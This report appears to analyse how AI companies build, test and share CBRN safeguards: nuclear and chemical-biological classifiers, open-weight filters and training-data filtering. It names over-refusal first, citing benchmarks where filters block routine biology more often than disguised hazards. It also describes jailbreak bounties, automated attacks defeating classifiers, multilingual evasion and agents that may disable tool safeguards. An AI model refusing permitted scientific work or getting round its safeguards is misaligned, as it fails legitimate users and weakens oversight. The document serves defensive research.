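In its March 2025 tiers, the forum recommended that public reports on benchmarks include one sample question, with any hazardous details redacted. Three of its founding members published model reports over the next four months, and none included one. The request was small and the forum had drawn it up with its own members, so the omission suggests that its recommendations have limited force. The gaps in information about how testers got the best performance are easier to explain, because the forum had placed those details in the trusted tier.

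All three companies released these reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose the reports because they were among the most detailed available, and had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. Their findings describe practice in spring 2025 and may understate the quality of newer reports.

### Other languages and biological tools

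In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published briefs on two gaps in existing tests, the first of which is language coverage. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that CBRN tests are especially concentrated in English. Attackers can translate a request into a language in which the model has had little safety training, mix languages within a prompt, or write one language in another's script.

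Government institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested safeguards with more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. Protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest area, especially outside English. The AI graders also disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu. The exercise covered five kinds of harm and was not a CBRN test, so it gives only indirect evidence about biology filters. The forum says it is unclear whether safety failures outside English come from the model, the classifiers around it or both. Companies would have to test the model and the finished product separately to find out which part to fix, because retraining the model won't fix a faulty classifier.

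Translating an English test is not enough, because a translation can lose the meaning of a prompt or miss harms that have no English equivalent. If the English questions have leaked into training data, the translated ones may be compromised too. The forum also wants a separate measure of uplift for each language, because the same chatbot answer gives more uplift to someone who can find little on the subject in their own language than to someone who can read about it in English. To measure this, testers need to know what a web search in that language would find.

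Few people have both the language skills and the expertise in weapons science to write such tests, and export controls may restrict who can see the questions. Hazardous material could also leak through any translator or translation service. The forum therefore calls for shared testing infrastructure with controlled access, and suggests government safety institutes as partners. It has not announced a common multilingual CBRN test.

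The second gap concerns AI agents, which carry out a series of steps and operate other software, including specialised AI tools that can help design or analyse biological material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* warns that an agent could let people without the necessary training use these tools, and could help experts do more than they could before. A company may miss both risks if it tests the agent and the tool separately, so the forum recommends testing them together.

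Filters that look at one prompt and one answer may miss a harmful pattern spread over several requests to tools, pieces of code and files. The forum says that monitoring for agents should therefore differ from monitoring for chatbots, but notes that data to train classifiers for agents may be hard to find. It also cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. The brief sets out research questions and does not provide a common test.

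### One vocabulary, two thresholds

Even with complete tests, companies would have to decide what score shows that a model is too dangerous. The table compares two members' thresholds as the Frontier Model Forum recorded them in May 2025. Companies revise their frameworks, so the wording may have changed since.

| | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | OpenAI, High |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | Individuals or groups with a basic background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Novices with a basic relevant technical background |
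| How much help | The model can "significantly assist" them | The model gives "meaningful" assistance |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known biological and chemical threats |
| Point of comparison | Online resources at the level of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Time and money | Attackers have funding and up to a year | The forum's summary gives no assumption |
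| Next level up | The model substantially improves the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full process of making a regulated or new one without human intervention |

Both companies use a fixed year for comparison. If a company instead compared each new model with whatever was available at the time, including last year's chatbots, every increase in risk could look small even if the total was large. However, a fixed baseline becomes less realistic as other resources improve.

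The choice of baseline year can also change whether a model's help counts as uplift. Suppose a model helps novices with a task they could have managed with the online resources of 2023, but not with the tools of 2021. OpenAI would count this as uplift under its 2021 baseline, but Anthropic would not under its 2023 baseline. The two companies could give the model the same test, get the same score, report it exactly as STREAM recommends and still disagree about whether the model needs stronger filters.

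The forum suggested in the same brief that agreeing on what "significant" uplift means may be useful. Its publication list, which runs to the end of July 2026, contains no later paper devoted to biological thresholds.

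## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US government

Companies can hire virologists to decide which questions about viruses are dangerous, but they can't easily write a filter for nuclear weapons because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that monitors the country's nuclear stockpile, and the department's national laboratories. The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic promised to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum.

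### From a secret test to a usable list

The work began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to develop nuclear weapons. They did so in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

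After a year of testing, NNSA knew more about which conversations should cause concern, but Anthropic's staff would build the filter. The agency therefore drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company. Anthropic could thus benefit from some of the secret work without receiving classified details. Neither side has published the list.

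The list has to be safe to share, which probably limits the classifier. For example, NNSA's specialists might know of a dull technical question that hardly anyone outside a weapons programme would ask. If the reason it matters is secret, listing the question would reveal part of the secret, so the agency might leave it off. The classifier could then miss that question however well Anthropic built it. The forum's reporting tiers for biology address a similar tension, but a company applying them at least knows what it is withholding.

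Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, which the company compares to a spam filter. The company has not explained whether the teams trained a model on labelled examples or gave an existing model the indicators as instructions. A rival that had the list and wanted to copy the work could write instructions quickly, but training a new model would take longer.

### Testing without secrets or users' conversations

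Testing the filter on real conversations and having nuclear experts identify its errors would have meant sharing Claude users' chats with NNSA, a national security agency. NNSA could instead have supplied examples of the conversations that concern it most, but some of those are presumably classified. Anthropic says that working around these limits on sharing data was harder than the technical work.

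Anthropic and NNSA settled on synthetic prompts, which an AI developer generates for testing instead of collecting from real users. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, each with an expected label of harmful or benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on their comments and repeated the process.

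An invented prompt might have a student ask how hospitals store a radioactive tracer. If the classifier flags it, NNSA can tell Anthropic that the flag is wrong. Anthropic then learns that the classifier reacts too strongly to mentions of radioactive material, without sharing a real student's conversation. NNSA reveals no secrets, since hospitals' use of tracers is public knowledge.

If NNSA says that an innocent-looking prompt is concerning, it reveals that the subject is sensitive, so it may sometimes prefer to keep quiet. Its checks were therefore probably better at correcting false alarms than at finding missed threats.

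Another weakness is that the test contained only what the two sides thought to include. Anthropic acknowledges that the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and that real traffic was "more complex and surprising". It is also unclear whether the final test used new prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, while Anthropic mentions them only for testing. If the developers kept correcting the classifier against the same prompts, the final score partly measures how well they fixed mistakes they already knew about.

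### What the scores imply

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic didn't publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but the proportions can be calculated from these figures. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. The mistakes made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so the share of prompts that were harmful was 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%.

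A test of 300 prompts would therefore have included about 219 harmful prompts and 81 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. The real numbers may be a little higher, since FedScoop reported "more than 300" prompts.

The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts in the test, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. By the usual statistical convention, the test can't rule out a true false-positive rate of up to about 4%. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 81 prompts are too few to support that conclusion.

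The detection rate is uncertain too. With about 219 harmful prompts in the test, the true rate could plausibly be from 91% to 97%. Both ranges assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts, but someone who wants a weapon has good reason to make their conversations different.

Press coverage emphasized the overall accuracy of 96%, the least informative of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. The same classifier would have scored 97.4% if half of the prompts had been harmless. Overall accuracy would be almost uninformative in real traffic, because if 10 conversations in a million were harmful, a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

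### Ten conversations in a million

Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare but gives no figure for how many are harmful. Suppose 10 in every million conversations are harmful. At the reported detection rate, the classifier would catch 9 or 10 of them. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise at three false-positive rates, and how large a test a company would need to establish each rate.

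| False-positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flags that are right | Harmless test prompts needed, with no errors, to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | About 1 in 4,200 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 100 | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About 1 in 2 | 300,000 |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong. Anthropic's test was only large enough to establish the 4% rate. Nobody is likely to write 300,000 synthetic prompts by hand and have NNSA check them, so a company can only learn whether its false-positive rate is low enough by running the filter on real traffic.

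The table probably overstates the number of false alarms, because nearly all of a million conversations have nothing to do with nuclear technology and the classifier should rarely flag those. If only 1,000 of the million touched on nuclear subjects, and all the false alarms came from those, a 4% rate would produce about 40 false alarms, and about one flag in five would be right. The number of false alarms therefore depends heavily on how many people are discussing nuclear subjects for innocent reasons, which can change quickly.

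Anthropic deployed the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations about those events. Anthropic cleared them through a second step, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that people were only discussing current affairs.

A second review can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the table's middle row and kept every real case, 1,000 false alarms would fall to 10, and about half of the remaining flags would be correct. Anthropic hasn't published how many flags the second step dismisses or whether it ever dismisses a real threat. The step also takes time, so it is better suited to monitoring conversations than to deciding whether to block an answer while the user waits.

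Anthropic says that the classifier also caught concerning content in deployment. In its example, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's own red-teamers had written for routine tests. The red-teamers didn't know that the classifier was running, which made this a useful blind test, but their prompts may be much easier to spot than questions from someone hiding their purpose. Anthropic gives no count of these detections and doesn't describe a case in which the classifier caught a real user seeking a weapon.

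### Whether Claude had any secrets to give

A classifier can sort conversations accurately without protecting anything of value. Gault (2025) asked in *Anthropic Has a Plan* whether the nuclear classifier would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the exercise is "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier to stop it from revealing them serves no purpose.

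NNSA's red-teaming findings remain undisclosed, so outsiders don't know whether Claude ever told the testers anything that worried them. NNSA wrote its indicators after a year of this testing, which suggests that it thought some conversations were worth watching for. But the agency could have reached that view from its general knowledge of nuclear weapons, even if Claude never gave a dangerous answer.

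Her argument is weaker if the danger comes from public information rather than secrets. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write that a group without state backing might be able to build a crude nuclear device using public information. They also report experts' concern that a model could gather large amounts of scattered public material, draw conclusions from it and even fill in redactions. A model could do this without having seen a classified document.

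The classifier can also flag a person who is trying to develop a weapon, even if Claude's answers would be useless to them. Its value for this purpose depends on how often such people reveal their intentions to a chatbot, and Anthropic has published no evidence on that.

Khlaaf's objection therefore works well against the claim that this classifier prevents users from building a bomb, but less well against using it to monitor for suspicious behaviour. The reply about public information, however, weakens the case for filtering knowledge. If enough information for a crude device is already public, lack of knowledge can't be what stops most would-be builders, and the filter withholds information they could find elsewhere.

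### Material as the main barrier

The Frontier Model Forum reached a similar conclusion after working with nuclear security experts in 2025. Its *Research Update* (January 2026) identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, more than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. It suggests that testing and strengthening the physical and cyber security of nuclear sites may be more appropriate than focusing on what AI models can do.

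The experts met in workshops that the forum funded and held with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a non-governmental organisation. The forum describes a series of virtual and in-person workshops, but Lackner and Kara, who wrote the Vienna centre's report, mention two virtual meetings, in July and October, and separate consultations.

Participants worried most about the theft of nuclear material that could be usable in a weapon, and about sabotage that causes a nuclear facility to release radiation. They thought AI would help most with choosing a target and planning an attack, by combining public information that is too extensive and technical for most people to use. Some doubted how much of this was new, since older software can also sift through large amounts of data. Completing an attack on the highest-risk facilities would probably still require physical access.

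These findings suggest that a classifier like Anthropic's could miss someone planning a theft, because NNSA designed its indicators to pick out conversations about developing nuclear weapons. A would-be thief might instead ask about a power station's suppliers, planning documents or staff without mentioning a weapon. The forum notes that knowledge that is harmful in isolation is harder to identify in this field than in biology or chemistry. A filter for this kind of misuse might have to look for an unusual interest in one site across many conversations, but a journalist or a worried neighbour could show the same interest.

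Lackner and Kara concluded that responsibility for dealing with these risks will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. One reason is that attackers can easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models, so a nuclear operator has to assume that some attackers will have an unfiltered model whatever Anthropic or OpenAI does. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits the AI companies that fund the forum. Lackner and Kara describe their work as independent research and its views as their own.

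The workshops' scope limits how far their findings apply to Anthropic's classifier. The organisers focused on the security of materials and facilities, partly because making progress on weapons development would have required classified information. The experts therefore didn't examine whether a frontier model could help design a weapon. Their point about material also applies best to terrorists and other groups without state backing. A government that already has suitable material may lack knowledge instead, and Axios' example of a user the classifier is meant to catch was a spy seeking secrets about weapons development. A filter on knowledge therefore makes more sense against such a spy than against a terrorist who has no uranium.

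### Whether other companies received it

In its announcement, Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, in the hope that any developer could use it as a blueprint for working with NNSA. Anthropic also said it was "making these resources available" to other leading AI companies, but didn't specify whether it meant a method, the list of indicators, the test prompts or the finished classifier.

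An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. That may be true for developers that have the classifier or the list of indicators. A developer with only a description of the method would need NNSA to supply indicators and check its results, which could take a while, judging by Anthropic's year of red-teaming. NNSA could shorten the process by giving every developer the same list, but it has not said publicly that it will.

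No public source confirms that Anthropic kept its promise to the Frontier Model Forum. In a December 2025 version of its nuclear workstream page, the forum listed the Axios story about the classifier as the only news item but didn't mention receiving anything. Its January update links to Anthropic's work as an example of a possible safeguard but also doesn't say that members had it. Anthropic may well have shared the approach privately, but it hasn't publicly confirmed this the way it did for the Virology Capabilities Test.

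No other developer has publicly said that it adopted the classifier or built its own version with NNSA. OpenAI seems well placed to do so, since NNSA (2025) reported a week after Anthropic's announcement that its Los Alamos laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. That work was meant to speed up national security research, though, and did not depend on filtering what the public asks ChatGPT. OpenAI may also have felt less need for a filter because its "High" threshold, as the forum recorded it, didn't mention nuclear threats.

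It is also unclear whether Anthropic and NNSA kept working together in 2026. In August 2025 Anthropic said their evaluations were continuing. Its relations with the US government then deteriorated. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk because it refused to release its technology for "any lawful use", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. NNSA is part of the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, so neither decision necessarily ended the partnership.

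Some cooperation with other agencies continued despite the dispute. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test sensitive government computer systems. The White House also approved an arrangement to keep supplying models to the National Security Agency (NSA), a signals intelligence agency separate from NNSA. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists further government agreements in October 2026, including a commitment of $150 million over three years to a federal programme for AI in science. None of these agreements concerns the nuclear classifier, and neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published an update on its performance since the preliminary results of August 2025.

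## Classifiers that screen chemical and biological conversations

Anthropic has said little about how it trained its nuclear classifier, but it has published the method behind its broader CBRN classifiers in some detail. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because they start from a constitution, a set of written rules on what the filter should allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in January 2025. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that needs much less computing power. Both papers report Anthropic's tests of its own systems, although outsiders did much of the attacking.

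### From written rules to a filter

Sharma and colleagues published the rules for a version that covers only chemical weapons. The rules describe what to block, such as help with producing the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly, and what to allow, including the chemistry of cooking, batteries and water purification. The allowed topics also include crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag wrongdoing in general.

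A language model that Anthropic trained to be helpful even when this is harmful then writes questions and answers on the topics in the rules. The developers discard refusals and multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known styles of jailbreak. They also add ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors instead of its users. Finally, they train two classifiers on the labelled examples, one for prompts and one for answers.

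The main advantage of this method is speed. If Anthropic's specialists identify a new danger, they can add a line to the rules and generate examples without waiting for someone to ask about it. Adding examples generated from the rules describing harmless content improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter cut-off without blocking more of it.

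### Two systems behind the 2025 results

Anthropic first tested a prototype with a bug bounty that paid outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong.

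They illustrated the point with a simple model. A novice has a 95% chance of completing each step if the answer is fully detailed, and a 50% chance if it has half the detail. Based on the bounty's most successful participant, they assumed that an attacker would get full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance of completing a step would then be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. Over ten steps, the novice's chance of success would be 60% with an unguarded model and 7% with a guarded one. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second attempts, though a real novice could ask follow-up questions. It shows why partial protection might help a lot, but doesn't estimate how much.

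About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the bounty. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten CBRN questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which would make it useless in practice.

The low refusal rate in the paper comes from a second system, which covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks that the developers had kept out of training, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to below 5% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The bounty's participants never attacked this system. In the 2025 results, one filter resisted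 determined people and a different one refused few ordinary requests, so the results don't show that a single filter could do both.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed weaknesses in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer together with its prompt. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce the compute needed.

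Most of the savings in computation came from screening in two stages. In the final system, a linear probe first applies a simple formula to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that drew out answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight CBRN questions.

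| System | Computing cost of the filter (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

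The cost fell sharply, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage system, they would have found fewer than two on average, so this result is little evidence of improvement. Even at the first system's rate, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming the attempts were independent.

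Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They had also failed to find one that fully defeated the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it matters because a state or a well-funded group would have more in common with those experts than with the average bounty participant.

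A successful jailbreak can leave an attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using graduate-level science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The gap between the two is concerning because attackers may find methods that reduce a model's abilities less.

### What Anthropic published and what it kept

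The two papers describe a method other companies can use, with training formulas, prompt templates, test designs and a sample set of rules for chemical weapons. Anthropic did not publish the production rules, the training data or the classifiers' weights, and Sharma and colleagues left out some details of the method for security reasons. A rival could build a similar system from what is public, but it would need its own specialists to write rules for biology and its own testers to attack the result.

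The weights might be less useful to other companies than they sound, even if Anthropic were willing to share them. The probe is built for the internal activations of one Claude model, so it wouldn't work on Gemini or GPT. The second stage is a modified version of Claude Haiku 4.5, so sharing it would mean giving a competitor a commercial model. The training examples would transfer much better, because another company could use them to train classifiers and probes for its own models. But they contain detailed answers to dangerous questions, which makes them one of the worst things to leak.

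OpenAI documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues describe a broadly similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology and a more expensive one examines those that are. Running a cheap check first is a fairly obvious way to save money, so the companies may have arrived at it independently, though one could have learned from the other.

### Filters that anyone can download

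The clearest case of a developer adopting Anthropic's method is Astroware AI, a US company that is not one of the large developers. In July 2026 it released an open-weight classifier, which *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes as the first open implementation of the method. Astroware wrote rules for 46 policy areas, including one each for chemical weapons, biological weapons, and radiological and nuclear weapons, and generated about 1.26 million training examples. For each harmful topic it also wrote a harmless counterpart with similar vocabulary, so that the classifier would have to learn to recognize intent instead of keywords. Training the smaller of the classifier's two versions took eight hours on two high-end processors.

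On seven public tests of general safety, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. These are the developers' own measurements, and they average over subjects such as fraud and hate speech, so they don't show how well it detects CBRN requests. It checks only prompts, so it would miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt. In a separate multilingual test, it wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in the group of South Asian languages that included Hindi.

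OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with open weights in October 2025. A developer gives the model a written policy along with the text to classify, and can change the policy without retraining the model. This could be a convenient way for companies to share a filter, since several of them could download the same model and apply the same biology policy. Someone with expertise in weapons would still have to write that policy.

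Open weights are most useful to developers who can't afford a safeguards team. A start-up offering a chatbot for laboratory work could run one of these filters on its own servers, without sending customers' conversations to a competitor. Outsiders can also audit an open filter. A virologist could run a thousand harmless questions through it and publish the false-positive rate. To test Anthropic's filter, she would have to send the questions to Claude and would perhaps lose her account.

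The same access helps an attacker, who can make millions of attempts against a private copy without leaving records or risking a ban. Automated tools helped experts defeat one of Anthropic's filters without access to its weights, and would presumably be more effective with that access. An attacker who got an input past the private copy could then use it against every service that ran the same filter.

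How serious this is depends on whether an attack on the public copy also works on the filters companies use. The attack might fail if a company has retrained the open filter on its own examples or combined it with a secret one. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an attacker would have the model but might not know the policy a company has given it. Small developers benefit most from open filters but may not take these precautions. Without an open filter, though, they would often have no filter at all, so releasing general-purpose classifiers seems reasonable. The case for releasing the exact filter that protects a frontier model is much weaker, because its developer can already run it and would gain little from publishing the weights.

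### Refusals of legitimate biology

Filters can also stop scientists from doing their jobs. In May 2026, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer at the biotech company American Wetware, said of using frontier AI that "my daily experience is one of frustration", according to *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* by the biotech company LatchBio. He and colleagues at LatchBio set out to measure the problem. They are independent of the AI developers but would benefit from looser filters.

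*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. Sixty-one were routine analyses adapted from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, a task similar to antivenom research. The other 46 were fictional requests that concealed a hazard. The researchers ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools.

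Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the company's filter before the model had processed the task. GPT-5.5 itself declined only 4% of routine tasks, but OpenAI's filter blocked another 40%. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the stricter filters were reacting to biological language in general.

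The design probably exaggerates how badly filters perform. The routine tasks contained many alarming words, while the specialists avoided such words in the hazardous tasks and hid the danger in attached data, so a filter that relies mainly on wording was bound to perform poorly. The researchers also deliberately chose routine tasks that might cause trouble, so the 74% is not the share of all biological work that a company blocks. They don't claim that an ideal system would accept every one of these tasks.

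*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, which also has an interest in the result. The benchmark has 141 prompts, in sets of three that ask for the same kind of protein design but change the target. One set asks for a protein that binds to a human receptor, one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and one that binds to a bacterial toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

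A high refusal rate didn't mean a model was good at telling risky targets from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. A model that refuses 90% of risky prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8, and a model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without detecting more of the risky prompts, so it had probably begun to refuse more harmless ones. In these scores, refusing a risky target counts as correct, although a scientist may have a good reason to study a toxin.

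Refusal rates can also depend on how a developer sets up the model. Weidener and colleagues tested this with four companies' models by changing the general instructions that came before each prompt. Refusal rates changed by less than 7 percentage points for Anthropic and by between 27 and 87 points for the other three companies. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, which again suggests a filter around the model.

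Unlike studies in which systems missed concealed dangers, *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 always refused a task whose harmful purpose was deliberately disguised. GPT-5.4 was the only model that ever refused a task about programming a laboratory robot. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused few requests of any kind. Biologists and attackers whom one company turns away can therefore often get help from another.

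### More evidence on catching chemistry, more on refusing biology

These three studies concern biology, whereas Anthropic's 2025 automated jailbreak tests covered only chemical weapons. The bounties mixed questions from across CBRN, so they don't give a separate rate for biology. SecureBio's BioTIER test partly fills this gap.

The best figures on how often classifiers flag harmless chemistry come from Anthropic itself and describe its 2025 system. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general academic exam, but 26% of those from a much harder graduate-level test. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations with real chatbot users, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so newer ones may do better.

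The successor's refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over everything people ask Claude, so it doesn't show how often scientists are refused. The rate amounts to 500 refusals per million requests. If 5,000 of those million requests involved advanced chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on them, scientists would have one in ten of these requests refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, when used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did, but the main results don't include a refusal rate for scientists.

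### Access for vetted scientists

A company can be strict with anonymous users and block less legitimate research if it finds out who is asking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have trusted-access programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (September 2026). In biology, such a programme can lift some filters for a vaccine researcher and leave them in place for everyone else.

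Anthropic also has a milder alternative to refusal. Its leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that the company considers safer in those fields. Scientists still get an answer, but it may be worse, and a study that counted only refusals would not measure any drop in quality.

A scientist who uses three companies' models may have to be vetted three times. One organisation could instead check the scientist's identity, employer and approved research, which are the same whichever chatbot they use, and vouch for them to several companies. Deciding what to unlock is harder to share, because the companies set their own thresholds and their models differ in ability. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) cites a proposal by Carter and Butchello of NTI Bio, a biosecurity organisation, for tiered access to specialised biological AI tools. Common tiers might let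 companies agree on what a check establishes about a scientist and still decide for themselves what access to give.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI companies could "piggyback on" the protocols drug companies already have for handling dangerous material. Each AI company could then ask a scientist's employer directly, so rivals wouldn't have to exchange customer lists. But rules about who may enter a laboratory don't necessarily cover what an employee may ask a chatbot. Scientists at small companies or poorly funded universities may have no comparable rules and could be left with the strictest filters.

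Official paperwork can also mislead, as the chikungunya grant application did about its researchers' military ties. If several companies relied on one check, a single mistake or stolen account could give the wrong person access to all their models at once. In a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists don't yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology. But he thought that scientists and policymakers were unprepared for it, and that one serious mistake could destroy public trust in science for years.

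A shared check would also need a way to withdraw approval. If one company caught a vetted user misusing its model, every other company relying on the check would need to find out quickly. Companies might be able to share that warning under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, if its definition of a threat covers such a user.

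## Filters that remove weapons knowledge from training data

In July 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company employees from 13 countries proposed that AI developers share the filters that keep weapons-related content out of training data. The proposal is one item in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities that grew out of a conference in Singapore in May. The contributors included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Alibaba and ByteDance, which are not members of the Frontier Model Forum. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, sat on the steering committee.

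The document lists shared filters among its priorities for biological and chemical security, and gives bioweapon protocols as an example of what to remove. Its contributors reason that such filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having this content in its data. They don't specify what a shared filter would consist of, who would maintain it or who could have it. Because the document only sets research priorities, the employees who contributed did not commit their companies to anything.

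Both reasons are open to question. No developer needs a weapons protocol in its training data, but many would want to keep the related dual-use virology. Some parts of a filter are also easier to share than others.

The proposal matters most for open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only months. Because a downloaded copy can run without the developer's classifiers, any lasting protection has to be in the model itself. The Singapore contributors call careful filtering of training data the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. For a closed model, filtering adds another layer of protection, since a user who gets past the classifiers reaches a model with less knowledge of weapons.

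### From keywords to a cleaned data set

The fullest public account of such a filter is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. The filter removed biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

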